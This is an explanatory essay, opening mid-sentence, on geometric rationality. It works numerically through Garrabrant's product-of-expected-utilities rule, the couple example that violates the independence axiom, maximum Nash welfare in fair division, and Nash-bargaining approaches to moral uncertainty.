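where EU₁(L) is the expected utility of L according to u₁, and so on. The functions could belong to the members of a group or to one person's competing concerns. If one function has all the weight, the score is an ordinary expected utility, so the definition includes expected-utility maximizers as a special case.

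Only the outer average is geometric. Each member averages over outcomes in the ordinary way, and the agent then multiplies the results. The pseudonymous StrivingForLegibility (2024) proves in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* that an agent that used the geometric mean throughout would satisfy all the VNM axioms. Suppose an agent gives each outcome a positive value and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of those values. The logarithm of that mean is an expected utility, with the logarithm of the value as the utility function. The same argument works for the harmonic mean and many others, so an agent breaks the axioms only by mixing two kinds of average.

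A commenter on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* objects that the question makes no sense, because an agent's utility is defined as the function whose ordinary expectation its behavior maximizes. Garrabrant's formula is consistent with that definition for each member.

In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood instead proposes taking the geometric mean over outcomes. The two rules disagree about an example that Harwood takes from Joe Carlsmith. One option saves one randomly chosen person out of 1,000, and the other has a 1% chance of saving all 1,000. The geometric mean of the number of lives saved is 1 for the first option and 0 for the second, because the second has a 99% chance of saving nobody. But each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving under the first option and a 1% chance under the second. If each person is a member with a utility of 1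 for surviving and 0 for dying, Garrabrant's score is 0.001 for the first option and 0.01 for the second, so his rule picks the option that all 1,000 people would want.

### How well the four techniques fit

Nash bargaining fits the definition. If two members have equal weights and their utilities are zero at the disagreement point, the score is the square root of the Nash product.

Kelly betting fits Garrabrant's definition less well. When Ruth's possible future selves bargain over her money, each cares about only one outcome, so the inner average has no effect. The resulting ranking of bets satisfies the independence axiom. Garrabrant accepts that his definition is mainly about Nash bargaining.

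Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to one's confidence in it, and acts on it. Suppose Ruth is 70% sure that the Thai restaurant near her is better than the Greek one. If she uses Thompson sampling each evening, she eats Thai on 70% of evenings and keeps learning about both restaurants. Geometric maximization gives the same answer if we treat the two hypotheses as members of a group, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and give each a utility of 1 when Ruth picks the restaurant it implies is better and 0 otherwise. If she eats Thai with probability q, the weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities is q^0.7 × (1 − q)^0.3, which is largest at q = 0.7.

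The match depends on those all-or-nothing utilities. If the second hypothesis were that the Thai restaurant is 90% as good as the Greek one, the score would be largest at q = 1, but Thompson sampling would still send Ruth to the Greek restaurant on 30% of evenings.

As an example of Bayesian updating, suppose Ruth gives sun a 50% chance, cloud 30% and rain 20%, and then learns that it won't rain. She has to divide her confidence between sun (s) and cloud (c). Maximizing s^0.5 × c^0.3 gives 0.625 for sun and 0.375 for cloud, as Bayes' rule does. Maximizing the arithmetic version, 0.5s + 0.3c, would make her certain of sun. The full geometric product also contains a factor for rain, and setting that to zero would make the product zero, so Garrabrant lets the probability of rain approach zero instead.

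### A couple who break the independence axiom

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple who would choose Boston over Atlanta, but who would choose Atlanta as their fallback if one of them had a good chance of a job in California. He gives no numbers, so suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights. Alice gives Atlanta a utility of 1 and gives Boston and California 0.4 each. Bob gives Atlanta 0.2, Boston 0.6 and California 1. The table shows the product of their expected utilities, which ranks plans in the same order as the score.

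| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.437 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.368 |
| 5/12 chance of Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 0.65 | 0.433 | 0.282 |

Boston ranks above Atlanta when those are the only options, but Atlanta is the better fallback when Bob has an 80% chance of the California job. Both plans include the same chance of California, so under independence that chance should not affect how the other two cities rank. It does here because the ranking uses the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, which depends on the percentage change in each. Without California, choosing Atlanta over Boston lowers Bob's utility by two-thirds. With an 80% chance of California, choosing Atlanta as the fallback lowers his expected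 utility by only 9% and raises Alice's by 30%. Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California exceeds 1/12.

A weighted sum never produces this reversal. Whatever the chance of California, it favors Atlanta when Alice's weight is above 0.4 and Boston when her weight is below 0.4.

The last row of the table shows another violation. The couple prefers a gamble with a 5/12 chance of Atlanta to either city for certain, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. In Garrabrant's story, the couple moves to California if Bob gets the job, but the rule favors randomizing even then. With these numbers, they could raise their score from 0.437 to 0.441 by turning the job down about one time in nine and going to Atlanta.

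### Diamond's coin toss

The dispute about such preferences predates geometric rationality. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem with an example in which society must choose between two people with equal claims. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a single theater ticket, and a planner considers it equally good to give it to either. Independence then implies that a coin toss between the two is exactly as good as giving Bob the ticket, because mixing a 50% chance of "Bob gets it" into both options turns "Alice gets it" into the toss and leaves "Bob gets it" unchanged. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both of them a chance. The geometric score also ranks the toss higher. If the ticket is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the product of their expected utilities is 0 for either allocation and 0.25 for the toss.

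Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose for society must meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. He saw no reason to relax independence when a risk affects many people if one person facing risk must satisfy it.

Peitler and Schlag point out that this standard excludes both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because neither always selects what some VNM ranking puts on top. This is true even though Peitler lets the group use a different ranking in each bargaining problem. For example, an arbitrator with one item to give to either of two people would have to toss a coin under both solutions, but no VNM ranking puts the toss strictly first.

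A VNM planner who gives Alice and Bob equal weight can still toss the coin, but only as a way to break a tie.

### Paying to undo the plan

The more practical objection is that Alice and Bob will lose money. Suppose they choose Atlanta as their fallback, and Bob doesn't get the job. A trader then offers them a switch to Boston for a cent. If they recalculate, Boston scores 0.24 and Atlanta 0.20, so they pay for a fallback they could have chosen for free.

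Foresight does not protect the couple, just as it did not protect the agents with cyclic preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments*. If they foresaw the offer and expected to accept it, they would pay the trader a cent at the start to withdraw it, even though they could have kept their fallback for free by refusing to switch.

Recalculating can also lower both members' expected utility. Gustafsson (2021) makes this argument in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* against the view that we should give priority to people whose expected well-being is low. The geometric score also gives them priority, since an extra unit of expected utility raises the score more when it goes to the member who expects less. Suppose a coin toss will leave one of Alice and Bob with a utility of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. After the toss, they can take 0.4 from the winner to give the loser 0.2.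 This raises the product of their utilities from 0.09 to 0.15, so they do it whoever wins. Before the toss, each therefore expects (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4, but would expect 0.5 if they were going to leave the result alone.

### Keeping to the earlier plan

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the trader's offer. They chose a policy when Bob still had a good chance of California, and that policy was fair to Alice because Bob stood to gain so much from the job. Losing the job does not make the policy unfair. Decision theorists call such agents updateless, meaning they carry out the policy that was best before the news arrived. An updateless couple would also accept the result of the coin toss, and each would expect 0.5.

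The economist Mark Machina had defended violations of independence in a similar way in 1989. In his example, a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses demands another toss, arguing that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the other child the treat outright. The mother refuses because he has had his chance. Machina argued that the money pump assumes that an agent ignores risks once they are past, and that someone who rejects independence has no reason to ignore them.

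Planning across possible situations can also help the parts of one person. *Respecting your local preferences*, a post in Garrabrant's sequence, describes a hypothetical person who might be in any of five situations. In each, she divides her time between playing video games and trying to save the world. Her efforts to save the world are one to five times as likely to succeed, depending on the situation. The part of her that wants to save the world has a weight of 2/3, and the part that wants to play has a weight of 1/3.

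| How the parts bargain | Value to the world-saving part | Value to the playing part |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each situation | 10 | 1.67 |
| Once, over all five situations | 12 | 2 |

If the parts bargain separately in each situation, she spends a third of her time playing in every one. If they make a single bargain covering all five, she plays all the time in the two situations where her efforts matter least and never in the other three. Both parts do better under the single bargain, but only if the part that wants to play doesn't reopen it when she is in the fifth situation.

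This is the resoluteness that Gustafsson criticizes. Alice has a claim on Bob because he agreed to the plan, but it is less clear what a person owes a part of herself that would have gained if things had gone differently.

Garrabrant's version also requires more than keeping agreements. He thinks that if the job fell through before the couple had discussed a fallback, they should follow the plan they would have made. The right choice then depends on when we imagine them making that plan, which the definition leaves open. If they put Bob's chance at 80% last week and 5% last year, they would have chosen Atlanta last week but Boston last year, because 5% is below the 1/12 at which their preference switches.

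Another way to protect the couple is to describe the outcomes in more detail. A commenter suggested treating "Atlanta after Bob just missed a job in California" as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta". A single utility function could then rank Atlanta above Boston after the near miss and still rank plain Boston above plain Atlanta, so the couple would satisfy independence. But if outcomes can include whatever might have happened instead, we can make almost any pattern of choices satisfy the axiom.

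### Tossing the coin in secret

Peitler argues that the coin toss appeals to us for reasons that have nothing to do with independence. First, people care about procedures. Alice may mind losing a public toss less than having the planner simply pick Bob, and Bob may enjoy the ticket more if Alice had a chance at it too. A public toss then produces better outcomes, so an expected-utility maximizer can prefer it. Second, a toss is an obvious way to break a tie. Third, it stops a biased planner from favoring a friend. To set these reasons aside, Peitler asks whether we would still give up the VNM axioms for the sake of the toss if an unbiased planner tossed the coin in secret.

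In Diamond's example, the coin toss loses much of its appeal if it is secret, because Alice sees only that Bob got the ticket. Someone could still hold that the 50% chance was valuable to her even though she never knew about it. A planner who allocates many tickets has a better reason to toss in secret, since always choosing Bob would leave Alice with none. But that reason concerns how many tickets each person ends up with, which a VNM ranking can take into account.

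The married couple is harder for Peitler to explain. They don't randomize, since the employer decides whether Bob gets the job, and Atlanta and Boston are not tied, so only the first explanation could apply. Perhaps Bob minds Atlanta less because he had a good chance of something better. If that raised his utility for Atlanta from 0.2 to anything above 0.24, the product would favor Atlanta even after he didn't get the job.

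To test this, suppose the employer had secretly considered Bob for the job, given him an 80% chance and then chosen someone else. If a counselor who knew this told the couple to move to Atlanta because Bob had nearly got the job, Bob could reasonably object that the chance never benefited him. This suggests that the original plan seems fair largely because Bob knew about his chance and agreed to share its benefits. The agreement gives him a reason to move to Atlanta, but it doesn't show that unrealized chances matter in themselves.

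### Where to put the zero

A larger problem is that the theory's rankings depend on where each member's utility scale starts. Bob's preferences stay the same if we halve his utilities and add 0.5, which gives Atlanta 0.6, Boston 0.8 and California 1. All the numbers still lie between 0 and 1. But the product is now 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.32 for Boston, so the couple now prefers Atlanta with or without the job.

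Money and other quantities that cannot be negative seem to have a natural zero, but welfare does not, because a life or an experience can be bad. One commenter suggested that this is no obstacle if utilities are bounded, because we can always shift them until they are positive. But the size of the shift can determine which option is chosen, as it does with Bob's numbers.

For the couple, Nash's disagreement point might be staying where they are, living apart or arguing for another year, and each would give different products. Garrabrant suggests using a default world that gives everyone a non-negative utility, but he doesn't say how to find it. At the end of his sequence, he lists the question of where the zero points come from among the flaws he had not drawn attention to, and says he does not have a complete framework.

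*Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) uses a more exact rule of the same kind. It sets each member's worst outcome at zero and ranks acts by a weighted product of the members' expected utilities. Members may disagree about probabilities, and the weights depend on all their beliefs. This rule defines the zero point, but it gives an odd result for Alice and Bob. Atlanta is Bob's worst city, and Boston and California are tied as Alice's worst, so every city scores zero. With equal weights, the couple would be indifferent among the three cities, and their first choice would be a coin toss between Atlanta and California.

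### A preference or a procedure

Another critic in the comments accepts the product as a decision procedure but denies that it describes what a group prefers. A group may have practical reasons to use an inefficient or inconsistent rule, for instance because its members would lie under a better one. The critic thinks calling such a rule a form of rationality misleads people into rejecting the VNM axioms, and recommends older names such as "Nash bargaining". Garrabrant asks why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple does not.

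If a person is also made of parts, the critic needs some other way to tell the two cases apart. But the critic is right that a group can have a fair procedure without a preference for gambles. Alice and Bob could toss a coin and then let an ordinary expected-utility maximizer act for the winner. The agent that acts after the toss satisfies every axiom, and the fairness comes from using the toss to choose it.

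Payments between members can also remove the need for a gamble. Garrabrant assumes that Bob cannot efficiently compensate Alice for a decision as large as where to live. If he could, and if a unit of utility were worth the same amount of money to both, they would choose the city with the largest total utility and could use money to share the gains. They would choose Atlanta (total 1.2) over Boston (total 1.0) whatever the chance of California. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that when members can pay for any move along the frontier, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both maximize the total surplus and split it equally.

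Later work has shown that if every member has a positive weight, the rule selects exactly one combination of expected utilities, and it is on the Pareto frontier. For any point on the frontier that gives every member a positive utility, some set of weights makes the rule select it. Alice and Bob would move to California outright, for example, if Alice's weight were below about 0.35. An observer who infers the weights only from a group's choices can therefore describe any efficient choice as geometrically rational. The theory makes a testable prediction only when something else, such as an agreement or a voting rule, fixes the weights and zero points beforehand.

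## Dividing goods by maximizing the product of utilities

When a couple multiplies its members' utilities, the result depends on where each member's scale starts. This is less of a problem when people divide goods, because getting nothing is a natural zero. Suppose Alice and Bob inherit a boat, a car and a piano. Alice values them at 10, 8 and 6, and Bob at 5, 5 and 4. Values are additive, so a set of items is worth the sum of its items' values. The maximum Nash welfare rule chooses the division with the largest product of everyone's utilities. It is the Nash bargaining solution with a disagreement point at which everyone gets nothing.

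The rule ranks outcomes that involve no chance, so it does not by itself conflict with the independence axiom. A planner could follow it and satisfy the VNM axioms by maximizing the expected sum of the logarithms of the members' utilities. But by Harsanyi's theorem, this planner will reject some gambles that everyone wants. For example, Alice and Bob could each get a utility of 4 for certain, or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. Both expect 5 from the toss, but the planner refuses it because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1.

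### A market with equal incomes

Suppose first that Alice and Bob can share each item by dividing up the weeks of the year. The product of their utilities is largest when Alice has the boat all year and the car for 27.5% of the year, and Bob has the rest. Her share is worth 12.2 to her and his is worth 7.625 to him.

The Eisenberg–Gale program finds this division for any number of people. If vᵢⱼ is person i's value for item j and xᵢⱼ is the fraction of it that they receive, the program is to maximize

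log u₁ + … + log uₙ, where uᵢ = vᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + … + vᵢₘxᵢₘ

without handing out more than the whole of any item. The solution is what people would buy in a market where they all had the same income:

1. Giving person i slightly more of item j raises the sum of logarithms at the rate vᵢⱼ/uᵢ. At the maximum, each item goes only to people for whom this rate is highest, since moving some of it to them would otherwise raise the sum.
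2. Treat that highest rate as the item's price, pⱼ. Then vᵢⱼ/pⱼ equals uᵢ for the items that person i receives and is no larger for the others. Everyone therefore gets the items that offer them the most value for money.
3. Person i spends a total of (vᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + … + vᵢₘxᵢₘ)/uᵢ = 1, so everyone spends the same amount.

If Alice and Bob have $100 each, the boat costs about $82, the car $66 and the piano $52. Neither envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's share. Alice, for example, values Bob's share at 11.8, slightly less than her own. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) credits the economist Hal Varian with proposing this kind of market as a fair way to divide goods.

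### Items that nobody can split

Now suppose each item has to go to one person. The table shows five of the eight possible divisions. The other three do no better on any of the measures.

| Alice gets | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum | Product | Sum with Bob's values × 3 | Product with Bob's values × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Boat and car | 18 | 4 | 22 | 72 | 30 | 216 |
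| Boat and piano | 16 | 5 | 21 | 80 | 31 | 240 |
| Boat | 10 | 9 | 19 | 90 | 37 | 270 |
| Nothing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives everything to Alice, but if we triple Bob's utilities, it gives everything to Bob. Maximizing the product gives Alice the boat and Bob the car and piano in both cases.

Alice envies Bob, since his pair is worth 14 to her and the boat only 10. Some envy is often unavoidable with indivisible goods, as when two people want a single item. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, requires that whenever one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Without the car, Bob's bundle would be worth only 6 to Alice, so this division meets the standard.

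Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with additive values, every division that maximizes the product is Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good. It is efficient because any Pareto improvement would raise the product. They also show that if a division is not envy-free up to one good, moving one item raises the product. Suppose Alice has only the piano, which she values at 6, while Bob has the boat and the car, which she values at 10 and 8 and he values at 5 each. Alice would envy Bob even if he had only the car. The item to move is the one with the lowest ratio of Bob's value to Alice's, which is the boat. Giving it to Alice lowers Bob's utility from 10 to 5 but raises hers from 6 to 16, so the product rises from 60 to 80.

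In general, if Alice's envy survives the removal of any one item, Bob's bundle is worth more to her than her own bundle plus the chosen item. The item is therefore a smaller fraction of his bundle, by her values, than it would be of hers after the move. Because it has the lowest ratio, it is no larger a fraction of his bundle by his own values. He therefore loses a smaller fraction of his utility than the item would make up of hers, and this is exactly the condition for the product to rise. (If every division leaves someone with nothing, the rule first gives something to as many people as possible and then maximizes the product among them.)

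Either property is easy to achieve alone. When people take turns picking, envy is limited to one good, but the division can be inefficient. If Alice likes a lamp and a rug equally and happens to take the lamp, Bob may be left with the rug, which he hardly wants. Maximizing the sum of utilities is efficient but allows more envy. Maximizing the smallest utility also allows more envy.

### Why other formulas fail

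Other formulas also favor balanced divisions, but they still depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 identical coins, each worth 1 to her and 3 to him. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of their utilities gives her 25 coins and him 75. Ending her envy would require removing 50 of his coins, or 500 if they were dividing 1,000. The product rule gives each of them half the coins.

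*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) shows that, among rules that maximize some function of people's utilities, only maximum Nash welfare guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proves that it is still the only such rule if the guarantee is weakened to allow the removal of any fixed number of goods, even a hundred, to end someone's envy. The proof assumes that the function is continuous and strictly increasing when all utilities are positive. Like the coin example, it uses large numbers of identical goods.

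The result also depends on allowing people's values to be any positive numbers. Celine and colleagues note that if all values are whole numbers, a rule based on harmonic sums, which counts a utility of 3 as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, also guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. This rule sometimes produces a larger total utility than the product rule.

### The maximin share

Another test of fairness is whether Alice gets at least her maximin share. This is the most she could guarantee herself if she divided the items into as many bundles as there are people and took the last bundle left. With the boat, car and piano, her maximin share is 10, which is what she gets under the product rule.

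The rule can also give people less than this. Suppose Alice values three other items at 10, 16 and 6, and Bob values them at 0, 62 and 38. The product rule gives Alice only the first item, for a product of 10 × 100 = 1,000. Giving her the second item as well would reduce the product to 988, and giving her the third instead of the second would reduce it to 992. But she could have put the first and third items in one bundle and the second in another, which would have guaranteed her 16 whichever bundle she received.

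Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with n people, everyone gets at least

2 / (1 + √(4n − 3))

of their maximin share, and that no larger fraction is possible for this rule. The fraction is about 62% for two people, 50% for three and 33% for seven. Methods designed around the maximin share can guarantee two-thirds for any number of people.

The rule does much better on real cases. Spliddit, a nonprofit website for fair division, adopted it in May 2016. Users report their values by dividing 1,000 points among the items. The site's earlier method had puzzled a user who was dividing furniture with his brothers. When he tested it on three people and five equally valuable items, it gave one person three items and the others one each, which was enough to give everyone their maximin share of one item. The product rule gives two people two items each and the third person one. In the 1,281 cases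 that Caragiannis and colleagues collected from the site, the rule gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time, and never less than three-quarters of it. These figures assume that users reported their values honestly.

### How hard the best division is to find

Finding the division with the largest product is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. This holds even for two people with identical values. Their product is largest when the bundles are as equal in value as possible, so an algorithm would have to determine whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with the same total, which is a classic hard problem. Ordinary cases are manageable, though. Caragiannis and colleagues' program solved every Spliddit case in under three seconds, and took about 15 seconds on a case the size of one user's inheritance, with roughly 1,400 items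 and ten heirs.

For larger problems, researchers look for fast algorithms that come close to the maximum. Since 2018, the best of these had guaranteed a geometric mean of at least 69% of the largest possible. *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) improves on this by a small, unspecified amount. No fast algorithm can always reach 94% unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

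A division can come close to the maximum and still be unfair. If Alice gets the boat and car and Bob the piano, the geometric mean of their utilities is 89% of the maximum, but Bob would still envy her if she lost either item. *Improving Nash Social Welfare Approximations* criticizes earlier algorithms for losing the rule's fairness guarantees in this way. Another approach is to skip the maximization and look directly for efficient divisions that are envy-free up to one good. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) reports that a fast algorithm for this is known for any fixed number of people, but not for the general case.

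### Misreporting values

Alice can do better by lying. Suppose she reports values of 12, 2 and 10 for the boat, car and piano instead of her true values of 10, 8 and 6. Giving her the boat and piano then yields a product of 22 × 5 = 110, compared with 12 × 9 = 108 for the boat alone. She gets both, which are worth 16 to her, instead of just the boat, which is worth 10.

But the lie is risky if she doesn't know Bob's values. If Bob's values were 6, 4 and 4, lying would get her only the piano, worth 6, whereas telling the truth would get her the car and piano, worth 14. Caragiannis and colleagues do not consider lying a major problem on Spliddit, because users submit their values privately and most of them probably don't know exactly how the algorithm works. Subagents of one person might know each other's wishes much better. How much someone has to know to lie safely is an open question, according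 to *It's Not All Black and White* (2025).

Changing the rule would not remove the problem entirely. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a theorem by James Schummer that any rule that is efficient and never rewards lying must make one person a dictator, even when only two people are dividing goods they can split.

When goods can be split, a person who lies under the product rule can at most double their utility. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a group coordinates its lies, at least one member can at most double their utility, however large the group. But in a group of c people, one member's utility can grow by a factor of up to c + 1 without any other member losing. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) finds the same limit of two for a single voter who lies when a public budget is divided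 based on which projects voters approve. When people can only say whether or not they want each item, *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues) shows that even groups gain nothing by lying if ties are broken in a suitable way.

### Chores and items that overlap in value

The rule has no obvious counterpart for chores. If Alice and Bob divided the housework by maximizing the product of their disutilities, each would tend to get the tasks they most dislike. If they minimized it, one of them would do everything, because the other's disutility would then be zero, making the product zero.

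Mahara proved in 2025 that chores with additive costs always have a division that is both efficient and envy-free up to one chore, meaning that anyone's envy would end if they could drop one of their own chores. The question had been open for many years. The proof replaces the product with a weighted sum of costs. It uses a fixed-point theorem to find suitable weights for each person, then searches among the divisions that minimize the weighted sum. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) adds that the two properties can conflict when costs are not additive, and that the argument for the product does not directly cover mixtures of goods and chores either.

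The rule has difficulties with goods too when their values are not additive. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, two people divide four items but each can use only two. The first person values the items at 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the second at 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1. The rule gives the first two items to the first person and the other two to the second, because the product is then 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 1 × 3.5 = 3.5 if they split the first two. The second person would rather have either of the first two items alone than both of their own. When additional items add less and less value, as here, the rule guarantees only that people value their own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's with one item removed.

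### Unequal needs and claims

Because units don't matter, the rule doesn't account for differences in need. If Bob's numbers were three times larger because he needed the items three times as much, he would still get only the car and piano. A planner who thinks Bob should get more has to give him a larger exponent in the product. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) shows that when people can split the goods, this works like a market in which Bob has a larger income.

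With indivisible goods, the weighted rule's guarantee about envy no longer holds. Suppose Alice and Bob divide seven identical items and Bob is entitled to four times as much as Alice. The rule gives her one item and him six, because 1 × 6⁴ = 1,296 is more than 2 × 5⁴ = 1,250. Alice envies Bob because, relative to their entitlements, he has 6/4 = 1.5 items to her one. She would still envy him if he lost an item, since he would have 5/4 = 1.25. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (2019) uses examples like this to prove that no fixed number of removals always ends the envy.

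Alice's shortfall is smaller than it sounds. Her exact share of the seven items would be 1.4, so she is less than half an item short, as she is in the larger examples. Removing an item from Bob hardly affects the comparison because his claim is so large.

The couple could instead let whoever has the fewest items relative to their claim pick next, which would give Alice two items. The 2019 paper proves that this procedure always limits weighted envy to one good, though the result may be inefficient. It also gives more complicated methods that are efficient and have the same limit on envy.

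## Moral uncertainty as bargaining among moral theories

A person giving money away may not know which goals she ought to have. Suppose Ruth has $100 for charity. She has 60% credence, or confidence, in a moral theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors fighting climate change. Under each theory, only its own cause matters, and the hundredth dollar matters as much as the first. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022) discusses a similar donor. Ruth knows what each charity would do with the money, so more facts about the charities would not help her. Some philosophers think she should decide as if the two theories were bargaining over the $100.

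### Expected choiceworthiness

Ruth could follow the theory she finds most credible and give everything to health. But Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that this rule depends on how we count theories. Someone might have 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, with 9% in each of ten versions of it. Egoism would then be her favorite theory, although she is 90% sure it is false.

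The main rival to bargaining is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. If p₁, …, pₙ are Ruth's credences and C₁, …, Cₙ are the theories' choiceworthiness functions, she should maximize

EC(x) = p₁C₁(x) + … + pₙCₙ(x)

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness treats moral theories the way expected utility theory treats possible states of the world. It has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum, with credences as the weights. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

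If Ruth gives h dollars to health and the two theories' units are equal, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.6h + 0.4(100 − h) = 40 + 0.2h, so health should get everything. But suppose a dollar for the climate matters twice as much on the climate theory as a dollar for health does on the health theory. The total is then 0.6h + 0.8(100 − h) = 80 − 0.2h, so the climate should get everything. Neither theory specifies how its units compare with the other's. The comparison is even harder when one theory weighs benefits and the other absolutely forbids certain acts.

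The other difficulty is fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence determines the choice because the stakes are enormous under that theory. If Ruth had only 1% credence in the climate theory, but its units counted a thousand times as much, each dollar would be worth 0.99 if given to health and 10 if given to the climate. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. Some philosophers accept such conclusions. Ignoring high stakes can also seem wrong, as when someone kills a person for a slightly greater good because she is almost certain that killing is no worse than letting die.

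### Moral parliaments

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that a person unsure which moral theory is right imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. With 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism, she might live selfishly but donate some of her income to research on risks to human survival. The utilitarian delegates would get their way on this issue by giving up influence on other issues. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted that it left much undetermined.

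Newberry and Ord specify proportional-chances voting, under which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. A majority therefore has a reason to bargain with even a small minority, whose favorite option might otherwise win.

An example adapted from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) shows how this encourages compromise. A flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it but drowns those in the other. Doing nothing saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Suppose Ruth is evenly split between a theory that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

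| Option | Equal-status theory | Unequal-status theory |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 18 | 9 |
| Lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Doing nothing is neither theory's favorite, but all the delegates prefer it to the lottery, so they agree on it.

Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament can choose compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness never would. Suppose one extreme option is worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 4 on both. Expected choiceworthiness never favors the compromise, whatever the credences or exchange rate. But two equal blocs of delegates would expect 5 each from the lottery, so if they care about expected value, they would reject the compromise too. The parliament's real advantage is that its choice doesn't depend on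 the exchange rate between the theories. The delegates would always choose a compromise worth 6 on both, whereas expected choiceworthiness would favor an extreme option if one theory's units counted for twice as much.

To avoid acting on an option with very little support, Bostrom and Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. This can restore the majority's power. For Ruth's delegates, a 60–40 split of the money is worth the same as a lottery with those odds, so they have no reason to agree to the split. If they don't agree, health wins the vote and gets all $100.

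### Weighting the Nash product by credence

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the weighted Nash solution without the voting, using credences as the exponents. If the disagreement point is zero for both of Ruth's theories, she maximizes h^0.6 × (100 − h)^0.4, which is largest at h = 60.

| Rule | Health | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | $100 | $0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal units | $100 | $0 |
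| Expected choiceworthiness, climate units doubled | $0 | $100 |
| Weighted Nash solution | $60 | $40 |

The Nash solution does not depend on the units in which each theory measures value, so Ruth needs no exchange rate between theories, and a theory does not gain influence just because it assigns larger numbers to the stakes.

The solution still depends on how much is at stake in one choice compared with others according to the same theory. Suppose that each theory assigns 1 to its own favorite option and 0 to the other theory's favorite, and that both assign 0.7 to a third option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the solution selects the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

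### When theories cannot agree

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if talks broke down. Moral theories don't negotiate, so no fact about the world determines their disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three candidates: the worst available result for each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with probability equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and doing nothing. All three give Ruth a 60–40 split, but only because each theory values just one cause.

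Suppose that, on the health theory, a dollar for the climate is half as good as a dollar for health. Ruth's donation is then worth 50 + h/2 on that theory. If we measure gains from the theory's worst way of spending the money, which is worth 50, health still gets $60. If we measure them from doing nothing, Ruth maximizes (50 + h/2)^0.6 × (100 − h)^0.4, and health gets only $20. The health delegates now have more to lose from disagreement, which weakens their bargaining position.

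Using inaction as the disagreement point can even bring fanaticism back. Suppose two projects would each prevent a flood that would otherwise kill 1,000 people. One would also save another person, and the other would also save some insects. Ruth has 99% credence in a theory that counts only people and 1% in one that counts only insects. If the disagreement point is that nobody prevents the flood, the Nash solution selects the project that saves the insects, because saving one more person adds only 0.1% to the first theory's gain.

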